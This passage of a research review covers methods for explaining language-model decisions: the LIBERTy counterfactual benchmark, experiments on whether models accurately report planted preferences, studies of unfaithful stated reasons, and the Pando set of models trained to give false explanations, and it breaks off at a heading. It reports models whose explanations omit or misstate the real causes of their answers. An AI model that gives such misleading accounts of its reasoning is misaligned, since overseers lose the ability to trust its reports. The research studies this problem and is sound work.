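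## Texts generated from a known causal model: LIBERTy

When an editor rewrites a restaurant review to describe a worse meal, they can only guess what the diner would have written. In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues avoid this guess by generating the texts themselves. They wrote equations that determine the facts in each text and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o turn those facts into prose. They also recorded every random number, so they can rerun the process with one concept changed and see how the text changes.

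### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables, each with an equation that calculates it from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term covers every influence the model leaves out. For example, a plant's height in centimetres might be 10, plus 2 for every litre of water it received, plus noise.

Such a model can answer questions about a single case. Suppose a plant received 5 litres and grew to 23 cm. How tall would it have been with 8 litres? The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out three steps for finding the answer:

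1. Abduction: work out the noise from what happened. Without noise, the height would have been 10 + 10 = 20 cm, so the noise is 3.
2. Action: set the water to 8 litres.
3. Prediction: recalculate with the same noise, which gives 10 + 16 + 3 = 29 cm.

The result is called a structural counterfactual. Abduction is usually the hard part because researchers don't know the true equations and can't observe the noise, but Toker and colleagues know both.

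### A CV with one concept changed

For CV screening, the process starts by drawing a gender, a race and an age group at random. It then calculates education as

$$E = \text{round}\big(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \varepsilon_E\big),$$

limited to the range from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). $G$ is 0 for women and 1 for men, $A$ runs from 0 to 2 with age, and $R$ is 0 for Black, 1 for Hispanic, 2 for White and 3 for Asian applicants. The noise $\varepsilon_E$ is normally distributed. Toker and colleagues took inspiration from US labour statistics, but they don't claim that the equations describe the real world.

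Take an invented applicant, a Hispanic woman in the middle age group, so that $R = 1$, $A = 1$ and $G = 0$. The table applies the benchmark's equations to her with invented noise values, then changes her gender and keeps the noise the same:

| Concept | Calculation before rounding | Noise | Original | Gender changed to male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise | 0.40 | 1.20: bachelor's | 1.60: master's |
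| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age + noise | 0.25 | 0.95: medium | 1.40: medium |
| Work experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise | 0.10 | 0.90: 6–10 years | 1.20: 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status + noise | −0.15 | 0.35: no | 0.55: yes |
| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise | −0.10 | 0.20: no | 0.35: no |
| Quality | 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise | 0.35 | 0.95: potential hire | 1.55: recommended |

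GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from these facts, except for quality, which the screening model has to predict. To make the texts more varied, GPT-4o also receives a persona, which gives the applicant's motivation, a professional skill and a family anecdote, and a template, which is an outline based on a real personal statement. It runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most likely next word and the same prompt gives the same text. For the counterfactual, it receives the same persona and template with the new list of facts.

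Changing only "woman" to "man" would leave the bachelor's degree the same. Comparing the model's outputs for the original and edited texts gives the direct effect of the stated gender. The LIBERTy pair gives the total effect, which also includes the effects of the better degree and the volunteering.

The same thing happens in one of the published pairs, an interview with a nurse. Changing the nurse's gender from male to female also changed the nurse's department from psychiatry to intensive care, because gender is a term in the equation for department.

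### Data, models and methods

LIBERTy has three datasets, with texts of 310 to 350 words on average:

| | Workplace violence | Disease detection | CV screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Interview of a nurse by the personnel department | Forum post asking for medical advice | Personal statement |
| Outcome to predict | No violence, verbal or physical | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended |
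| Concepts | Gender, age, race, years as a nurse, licence, department, seniority | Seven symptoms, each absent, mild or strong | The first five in the table above, plus gender, race and age |
| Counterfactual pairs | 1,317 | 932 | 998 |

In the disease data, by contrast, the disease determines the symptoms. Changing a symptom therefore doesn't change the true disease, though it may well change a model's diagnosis.

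Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on five models. They trained three fairly small ones, DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), on 1,500 texts per dataset. They gave the other two, Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-4o, only a description of the task.

They tested eight explanation methods, five of which are forms of matching. These methods search a separate collection of texts for the three most similar ones that have the new value of the concept, and average the model's outputs for them. They differ in how they measure similarity:

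- Exact concept matching, the method that did best in the original *CEBaB* tests, looks for texts with the same predicted labels for all other concepts.
- Probability matching compares the predicted probabilities of all the concepts instead of their labels.
- Sentence matching uses a standard encoder trained to place texts with similar meanings close together.
- Pretrained matching uses DeBERTa as its developers released it.
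- Fine-tuned matching uses a DeBERTa trained to predict the outcome.

The sixth method uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit the text, with a prompt that names the concepts the change may affect and those that must stay the same. The seventh, LEACE, is a form of concept erasure. In one step, it calculates the smallest change to the activations that leaves a linear probe unable to predict the concept. Toker and colleagues used it only on the disease data, where removing a concept has a clear meaning (the patient doesn't have the symptom), and only on the three models they had trained. The last method, ConceptSHAP, ranks concepts over a whole dataset and gives no estimates for single texts.

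### Order-faithfulness

The benchmark's error score is the average of the three distances used in *CEBaB*. It penalizes a method that ranks every effect correctly but reports all of them at twice their size. Toker and colleagues therefore added a second score, based on the order-faithfulness requirement proposed by Gat and colleagues.

The score compares two changes to the same text. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their measured effects on the probabilities of the $K$ possible outcomes, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ a method's estimates. The score is the share of outcomes for which the method gets the order right:

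$$\text{OF} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{sign}(e_{1k}-e_{2k})=\text{sign}(m_{1k}-m_{2k})\big].$$

As an invented example, compare giving an applicant a doctorate with making the applicant older:

| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of the doctorate | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Measured effect of age | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Measured difference | −0.10 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
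| Estimated effect of the doctorate | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Estimated effect of age | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Estimated difference | −0.25 | +0.10 | +0.15 |

The two differences have the same sign for "not recommended" and "recommended" but not for "potential hire", so the score is 2/3. Doubling every estimate would not change the score, and guessing would give about 0.5 on average. Every disagreement counts equally, even when the two true effects are almost the same size.

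### Results

The averages below cover all three datasets and all five models, except for LEACE. Lower error and higher order-faithfulness are better.

| Method | Error, average | Order, average | Error, DeBERTa | Order, DeBERTa | Error, GPT-4o | Order, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Probability matching | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
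| Exact concept matching | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Sentence matching | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Pretrained matching | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Edits by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.42 | – | – |

Fine-tuned matching was best on both scores, but much of its lead comes from models that resemble its own encoder. Its error was less than half that of the next best method on DeBERTa, but only 0.04 lower on GPT-4o. An auditor of a large commercial model should expect results closer to those for GPT-4o.

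Gemini's edits and LEACE ordered the effects no better than guessing. For Llama on the disease data, the edits scored only 0.10, which is hard to explain by poor ordering alone. Ties may be responsible, because if two edits both leave the output unchanged, the estimated difference is zero and its sign cannot match that of a positive or negative difference.

LEACE's scores should be compared with those of other methods on the same three models and the same data, where fine-tuned matching had an average error of 0.29 and the edits 0.59. LEACE may also have been at a disadvantage because, according to the implementation notes, Toker and colleagues calculated the erasure from activations in the last layer but applied it to the embedding layer, where the network first turns words into numbers. A direction that encodes a symptom in one layer generally doesn't encode it in another. The result is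 therefore weak evidence against erasure as a method.

Many users want only a list of the most important concepts, so Toker and colleagues also ranked the concepts over each dataset by the size of their average effects. They published the top three for one model per dataset:

| | Workplace violence, Qwen | Disease detection, DeBERTa | CV screening, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effects | Gender, department, age | Light sensitivity, facial pain, dizziness | Experience, education, race |
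| Fine-tuned matching | Gender, seniority, age | Light sensitivity, dizziness, facial pain | Education, experience, age |
| Edits by Gemini | Gender, age, race | Weakness, dizziness, light sensitivity | Education, experience, socioeconomic status |
| LEACE | – | Dizziness, light sensitivity, headache | – |
| ConceptSHAP | Gender, race, seniority | Dizziness, congestion, weakness | – |

Every method missed at least one of the top three concepts on at least one dataset, though fine-tuned matching found all three in the disease data. Over the full rankings, ConceptSHAP ordered 33% to 45% of concept pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, which is worse than guessing. Probability matching, which uses only predicted concepts, ordered 75% to 88% correctly, close to the 78% to 88% for fine-tuned matching.

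All eight methods start from a given list of concepts. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) had three language models draw up the list. Each model diagnosed the disease texts, looked at small batches containing equal numbers of texts with each diagnosis, and proposed concepts that distinguished the diagnoses. The concepts matched the symptoms in LIBERTy's equations.

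This is encouraging, but anyone who read the posts would list the same symptoms, whether or not a model's diagnosis depends on them. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues then built a causal graph of each model's reasoning. The concepts that the graph linked directly to the diagnosis predicted it with 63% to 67% accuracy, compared with an average of 56% to 61% for sets that left out at least one of them. This tests only prediction, but LIBERTy's counterfactual pairs would have allowed a direct test of whether changing these concepts changes the diagnosis.

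### Why the edits fell behind

On *CEBaB*, ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.32 across five classifiers, compared with 0.58 for exact concept matching. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reference texts. In *CEBaB*, these are human edits that resemble a language model's. LIBERTy's reference texts follow from the equations, which Gemini isn't given. Even if Gemini were told that gender affects education, it could not predict whether this applicant would have had a master's degree, because that depends on the noise.

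An experiment by Gat and colleagues fits this explanation. They built a second benchmark from tweets on five political and religious subjects. They kept 30% of the tweets as they were and had GPT-4 rewrite the rest to sound as if someone of a given age, gender or job had written them. GPT-4 then edited the test tweets to produce the reference texts. ChatGPT's edits still had a much lower average error than the best form of matching (0.39 against 0.59). References written by a language model therefore don't put edits at a disadvantage when the references are themselves edits. However, the experiment made matching harder by allowing each tweet to be matched only with tweets on a different subject.

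Missing knock-on effects cannot be the main reason the edits did worse. If they were, the edits would also do worst where one concept affects many others, but they did worst on the disease data, where five of the seven symptoms affect no other symptom. Their error there was 0.67 and their order-faithfulness was 0.36. Exact concept matching also ignores knock-on effects, because it looks for texts in which all the other concepts stay the same, yet it beat the edits on average in all three datasets.

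Matching may have had an advantage because GPT-4o wrote the candidate texts from the same equations, personas and templates as the test texts, while Gemini wrote the edits. GPT-4o also often describes symptoms in stock phrases. In one published pair, both versions include a "gentle but persistent" headache and "extremely warm and very ill" feelings. A classifier trained on such texts can learn to rely on these phrases. Every match is likely to contain them, but Gemini's edits may not. This cannot be the whole reason either, because the edits did just as badly on the disease data for Llama and GPT-4o, which were not trained on these texts.

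The advantage is only partly artificial. A company that audits its screening model can search through CVs from the same pool of applicants that the model normally screens. But those CVs have many authors, so a match would differ from the original in more ways than it does in LIBERTy. The contents of the collection also affect the error. When Gat and colleagues expanded their *CEBaB* collection with reviews in which the wrong aspect had been edited, the L2 error of their matching method rose from 0.65 to 0.70. It rose to 0.83 for a version that had not learned to avoid such reviews. A fairer comparison on LIBERTy would have GPT-4o write the edits, or a different model write the candidates.

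The success of fine-tuned matching also reverses the result on *CEBaB*, where an encoder trained to predict the star rating did no better than picking a random review with the intended value. Both had an average error of 0.66. A plausible reason is that such an encoder places reviews with similar ratings close together, so the best match tends to have the same rating as the original, and the estimated effect comes out too small. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the outcome makes the encoder better at measuring which texts are similar for the task, but that should have helped on *CEBaB* too.

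The choice of prompt made little difference. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CV data and used the one they describe as the best, although it came third on both scores. The prompt that scored best listed all the concepts and let Gemini choose which to adjust. It lowered the error only from 0.57 to 0.54, still far above the 0.28 that fine-tuned matching averaged on the same models.

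The reversal also has an exception: for GPT-4o on the CV data, Gemini's edits had the lowest error of all methods, 0.43 against 0.50 for fine-tuned matching. This case is the closest to how companies might use a large language model for hiring, so the average ranking is a poor reason to reject edits for that use.

### Effects in the generator and in the model

Toker and colleagues also used the pairs to measure how strongly each model reacts to each concept. They added up the absolute changes in the three outcome probabilities and averaged the sum over all pairs, so the highest possible value is 2. For the two datasets in which the concepts affect the outcome, they calculated the same quantity for the true outcome from the equations:

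| Concept changed | True outcome | DeBERTa | Qwen | Llama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV: education | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| CV: work experience | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| CV: certificates | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| CV: race | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CV: age | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| CV: gender | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
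| Violence: department | 1.23 | 0.60 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 |
| Violence: race | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Violence: age | 1.15 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Violence: gender | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The first column describes the generator and the others describe the models. Work experience has a large effect on an applicant's true quality but only a small one on DeBERTa's prediction, so a method that reported 0.87 for DeBERTa would be wrong. LIBERTy scores methods against the models' own responses, as *CEBaB* does.

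GPT-4o reacted less than the trained models to most changes in race, gender and age. Toker and colleagues think this is probably because its developers trained it to give such attributes less weight, but the figures don't establish this. The three trained models learned from data in which these attributes affect the outcome. GPT-4o wasn't trained on that data, so one would expect it to react less anyway. It also reacted weakly to certificates, which nobody would train it to ignore, and Llama reacted about equally weakly to every concept in the violence data. Testing a version of GPT-4o from before its safety training would give better evidence.

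The main exception for GPT-4o is race in the violence data, where it reacted more strongly than any other model. It may have been reacting mostly to the department, since a nurse's race and gender both influence the department in the equations, and GPT-4o reacts strongly to it. GPT-4o reacted only weakly to age, which doesn't influence the department.

The same applies to the CVs, where race affects quality only through education. Changing an applicant from Black to Asian adds 1.2 to the education calculation, which in most cases raises the degree by at least one level. Race is among the three most important concepts for GPT-4o in this dataset, but the model could produce this result without using race at all, by rating applicants with better degrees higher.

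A method would therefore lose points for correctly reporting that GPT-4o ignores the stated race. Toker and colleagues argue that the equations don't have to be realistic, because the benchmark measures what affects the model. That holds for total effects within the generated data. But someone who wants to know whether a screening model discriminates needs the direct effect, measured by changing race while keeping education the same. LIBERTy's equations make this possible, but the published scores use total effects.

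### Silver counterfactuals

Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver". The counterfactuals are exact for this generator, but the generator and its texts are artificial. The benchmark gives the exact difference between the model's outputs for any pair of texts, but the texts may differ in more than the intended concepts because GPT-4o writes the whole text again.

One published CV pair changes the applicant's socioeconomic status from low to medium and leaves all the other listed concepts unchanged. In the original, the applicant has "persevered" despite a low socioeconomic background. In the counterfactual, the applicant has led teams and boosted clients' brand visibility, neither of which the original mentions. The opening paragraph is also worded differently, though it doesn't mention status. A screening model that prefers the second CV may be responding to the leadership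 experience, but the benchmark counts the whole difference in the model's response as the effect of status.

This is correct by the definition of a structural counterfactual, since GPT-4o wrote something different only because the status changed. If GPT-4o associates higher status with leadership, the added experience is a real effect of status in this generator. It may also be an accident, because changing one word in a prompt can alter all the text that follows. Accidental changes also inflate the sensitivity figures, because these add up absolute values and the changes can't cancel out. Llama's sensitivity of 0.21 to 0.23 for all seven concepts in the violence data might be little more than its reaction to new wording. Rewriting texts without changing any concept would show how large this reaction is.

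Thirteen annotators checked 349 individual texts and 312 pairs. They found 98% of the intended facts in the interviews and all of them in the disease texts, but only 85% in the CVs. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o is more reluctant to state sensitive facts about applicants. If a CV leaves out the applicant's race, changing the race in the list of facts may change nothing relevant in the text. For the pairs, annotators rated how plausible it was that the same person had written both texts in parallel worlds. The average was 4.4 out of 5, and 4.1 for the CVs. These ratings suggest that the pairs are realistic, but a plausible CV can still include an unintended promotion.

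Setting the temperature to zero makes the texts reproducible but does not prevent such accidents. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2025) treats the randomness in a model's choice of words as another noise term, which researchers can infer from a text and reuse for the counterfactual. This would allow more natural texts than temperature zero. However, when the researchers used the technique to study changes to the language model itself, changes aimed at gender also altered unrelated completions. Toker and colleagues mention the simpler option of generating several counterfactuals for each text and averaging the model's outputs. This would reduce the influence of accidental wording, but it would not remove the effect of any leadership experience that GPT-4o regularly adds for applicants of higher status.

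## Language models trained on random preference weights

The LIBERTy tests did not include asking the model what had affected its answer. To test how well asking works, researchers must know the true reasons, and the model must be unable to guess them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) met both conditions in *Self-Interpretability* by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to follow random preferences.

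### One hundred invented shoppers

They made up 100 agents, each of whom chooses between two options of one kind. Macbeth buys condos and Thor buys refrigerators. The options always differ on the same five attributes, and each agent has a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The agent picks the option with the higher score

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $x_i$ is its rescaled value. With invented weights and values that run from 0 to 1, one of Macbeth's choices might look like this:

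| Attribute | Weight | Condo A | Condo B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −54 | −24 |
| Ceiling height | +80 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +24 | +40 |
| Natural light | +20 | 0.8 | 0.3 | +16 | +6 |
| Quiet | −30 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −18 | −21 |
| Walkability | +50 | 0.7 | 0.4 | +35 | +20 |
| Total | | | | 3 | 21 |

Macbeth chooses condo B, although most buyers would probably prefer A, which is larger, brighter and in a more walkable area. Because the weights are random, common sense about condos doesn't help in guessing them.

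The training data contained 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all. Each example included the two options and the agent's choice, but not the weights.

### Recovering the weights a model uses

A single choice reveals only which total is higher. Plunkett and colleagues therefore had each trained model make 50 new choices for every agent and fitted a logistic regression to them. If $d_i$ is the rescaled difference between the two options on attribute $i$, and $p$ is the probability that the model picks the first option, the regression assumes that

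$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\beta_i d_i$$

and looks for the values of $\beta_i$ that best account for the model's choices. If a model keeps taking the condo with the higher ceiling even when it is worse in other ways, ceiling height gets a large positive $\beta$.

These fitted weights correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well but not perfectly. Plunkett and colleagues therefore scored the models' reports against the fitted weights, as *CEBaB* and LIBERTy score methods against a model's own responses.

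The fitted weights are estimates from only 50 choices, and fitting them assumes that the model adds up the attributes. Even a perfect report would therefore have a correlation with the fitted weights somewhat below 1.

### What the models reported

The researchers obtained each report by showing the model two options and asking how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, without stating its choice. They averaged ten reports per agent. Every choice and report took place in a separate conversation, so the model could not infer its preferences from its earlier choices.

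| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences, reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted preferences, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Other preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Other preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

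The first row compares the reports of the original models, which had never seen the agents' choices, with the weights that the trained models used. These correlations are low, so general knowledge could not have produced the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. If weights and reports were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the report had the right sign (for example, whether Macbeth likes or dislikes high ceilings) about 68% of the time. At 0.74, this rises to about 77%. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result for people reporting their own weights is a correlation of about 0.80.

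The third row shows results for models trained on correct reports for 50 agents and tested on the other 50, with the two halves then swapped. The target weights were used as the correct answers. The fitted weights would have been more accurate, but where the two differ, the model has probably kept some of its common-sense preferences, and training on the fitted weights might have taught it only to report those preferences.

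The last two rows come from 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing between breakfast cereals. The models had not been trained on these agents' choices, so they relied on their own ideas of what each agent would like. Of the three experiments, this one is closest to how people would use self-reports in practice, but it is also the least controlled. Common sense could produce both the choices and the reports, and the experiment did not check whether a different model could have predicted the weights equally well.

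Training on reports may also have taught the models how to use the scale. A model asked how heavily it weighted noise might answer +80 to mean that noise mattered a lot, when the correct answer under the scoring is −80 because less noise is better. Fifty or a hundred examples could correct this mistake and raise the correlation without improving the model's self-knowledge. Comparing the weights without their signs would show how much of the gain came from correcting the signs.

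### Access or a learned description

Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models used introspection to produce their reports. They concede that training the models on choices may also have taught them to describe those choices correctly. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. It occurs when an intervention changes a model's internal process and also makes the model report the change, but the report doesn't depend on the process. They compare it to a person who has read that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The person may correctly say that they do this without having noticed themselves doing it.

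The difference matters when conditions change. If later training made the model favour large condos for Macbeth, a stored description of his tastes could stay the same. Training also cannot supply a stored description for every situation that a model will meet.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) accept that the experiment controls well for guessing from the prompt, but they consider the source of the reports an open question. They add that anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate the weights without asking the model, as Plunkett and colleagues did to obtain their reference weights. A self-report would be more valuable if it revealed a factor that nobody had thought to vary. This experiment cannot test whether self-reports do that, because the prompt lists all five attributes.

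Lindsey (2026) takes a more favourable view in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, partly because of a related experiment by Wang and colleagues. They made a model prefer risky options using only a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to its activations, and the model could still describe itself as risk-seeking. Lindsey infers that this self-knowledge comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. However, a vector associated with risk might make both risky choices and the word "risk-seeking" more likely, which would be another case of causal bypassing.

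### Repeats on newer models

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on five open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned the choices, with correlations of about 0.9 between target and fitted weights, but only the largest began to report the planted preferences accurately. Reports by the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices, which the researchers could not explain.

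In a tuned version of the largest model, accurate reports appeared long after accurate choices. At step 1,000 of training, the fitted weights correlated with the targets at 0.82, but the reports correlated with the fitted weights at only 0.25. By step 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included a report. This delay is evidence that learning the choices doesn't automatically produce an accurate description of them, but the model could still have acquired a stored description later. The delay largely disappeared when the model could reason in writing before answering. In Google's Gemma-4 family, accurate reports again appeared only in the larger of two models, and reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor.

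Atkinson and colleagues then examined whether the same parts of the network produced both the choices and the reports. They trained 32 pairs of small add-on modules, each pair on the choices of one new character. One module in each pair was added to the early version of the model, whose reports were inaccurate, and the other to the late version, whose reports were accurate. They used attribution to score how much each part of a module contributed to the choice and to the report. The similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for the late-version modules and 0.08 for the early-version ones. When the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, the late-version modules needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the early-version ones to recover a given share of the module's effect on the other task.

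This would be expected if accurate reports depend on the same internal information as the choices. But all the accurate reporters used the late version and all the inaccurate ones used the early version, so longer training might explain both the accuracy and the similarity. In a comparison of 100 characters within the early version, which removes this problem, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.20. Scores for the two groups of modules also overlapped, so a low score for a single model is weak evidence of whether its reports are accurate.

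### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

The privileged access hypothesis is that a model should have an advantage over other models in explaining itself, because it can draw on its own internals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training different models to explain the same target model.

In one task, the target answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. In another, it had to predict the effect of replacing some of the target's activations with those from a different sentence. The researchers obtained the correct answers by making these changes and running the target again. The table shows how often each explainer's prediction was entirely correct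 when the target was Qwen3-8B:

| Explainer | Removing the hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the hint affected about half of them. When a hint does matter, asking an ordinary model whether it did would therefore usually give a false "no".

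In a third task, the explainers described which inputs activated particular features of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, and its close relative Llama-3-8B did just as well at 77.0, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The advantage therefore seems to depend on the explainer having activations similar to those of the model it explains. Singh and colleagues attribute it to architecture, because a model can use its own activations directly but has to translate another model's.

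That argument works best where the explainer receives activations as input. In the hint task it receives only text, so the 25-point gap needs another explanation. The trained copy of Qwen3-8B may work out internally how it would answer with and without the hint, which another model cannot do as accurately. This would be a form of privileged access, but an auditor could get the same information by running the model with and without the hint.

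*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) had Llama and Qwen models explain each other's behaviour and found no consistent advantage for models explaining themselves. The explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself. Barez and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that privileged access is possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. Success with hints may also overstate what training can achieve. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

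In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations stay accurate when its behaviour changes. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for changes in the behaviour itself. The behaviour still changed slightly, which made some of the original explanations incorrect. In those cases, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for refusals of requests. A model that had only memorised the training explanations would have matched the old behaviour.

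This is stronger evidence against a fixed self-description than the correlations from planted preferences. But without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. The tests also concerned the effect of only one known cue, which is simpler to report than five weights.

### Stated reasons without planted preferences

*Walk the Talk?* examined the explanations that unaltered models give for their answers. For each question, GPT-4o listed the concepts in the text and rewrote the question with one concept removed or changed. The researchers measured each concept's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and recorded how often the explanations cited the concept as a reason. They defined faithfulness as the correlation between effects and citation rates across the concepts in a question.

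One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who signed up to help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to answer who is generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
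| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and cited the question's ambiguity. When the text no longer mentioned wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help, though the question was just as ambiguous. The researchers think that safety training makes the model decline such questions when they mention social identity, and that its explanations omit this.

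The correlation for GPT-4o in this table is −0.50, but the published score is −0.34 because the researchers used a statistical model that pools information across questions. A model can score high despite a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, even though it hardly ever cited wealth, which had three-quarters as much effect as the concept it always cited.

On 30 questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, GPT-4o 0.56 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored lower, at 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30 respectively. With so few questions, the ranking of the models is uncertain. These scores are also not directly comparable with the 0.54 for planted preferences, because the researchers there asked for a signed number for every attribute, and a model may leave out a factor that it could report if asked.

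Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used a design closer to that of Plunkett and colleagues, but did not plant any preferences. Models including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The models also named the attribute that mattered most. Regressions fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, but the attribute a model named was the regression's main factor in only 61.0% of cases.

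Even 61.0% may be little better than informed guessing. An attribute can support a choice only if the chosen option is better on it, and usually no more than two of the four attributes qualify. If the ratings were evenly distributed, picking a qualifying attribute at random would match the regression roughly 50% to 60% of the time. Results also varied widely around the average, from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software without reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policies with reasoning.

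Stated reasons did worse still in a clinical test. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) removed concepts that a model had cited and checked whether its answer depended on them. It did for only 19.2% of 156 cited symptoms and 31.8% of anatomical findings, the best category reported. This test can be too strict, because if either of two symptoms is enough for a diagnosis, removing one doesn't change the answer even when the model uses both.

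An explanation can also be useful without listing every cause. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and reports that models' explanations of their own answers do help. GPT-3.5's explanation of the bake-sale answer could help an observer predict its answer if the men were doing something else, but not if their wealth were different. A model trained to give false reasons could mislead the observer in both cases.

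## Language models trained on hidden decision trees: Pando

*Pando* (April 2026) studies 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with about two billion parameters. Each was trained to follow a randomly generated rule, and some were trained to give true reasons for their decisions, some to give false reasons and some to give none. Because the researchers know each model's rule, they can measure whether an interpretability tool helps someone work it out, and whether the tool still helps when the model's own explanation is misleading.

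Each rule is a decision tree over some of ten named fields. In one of the three scenarios, the model decides whether to buy a car, given its brand, colour, year, price and six other fields. In the other two, it decides whether to watch a film and whether a request to an AI system violates policy. A tree of depth $d$ checks $d$ fields one after another, so it has $2^d$ endpoints, or leaves, each marked yes or no. One depth-3 tree leads to a yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The team trained 20 models for every combination of scenario, type of explanation and depth from one to four. They retrained any model that followed its tree in 95% or fewer of 2,000 new cases.

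A third of the models learned to answer only yes or no. Another third also learned to state the conditions behind the answer, such as low oversight, no logging and a risk above 70. The rest learned to state conditions from a second tree with entirely different fields. For the same request, one of these models might state that the user is unauthorised and the request is complex, although its yes or no answer still follows the original tree.

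### The elicitation confounder

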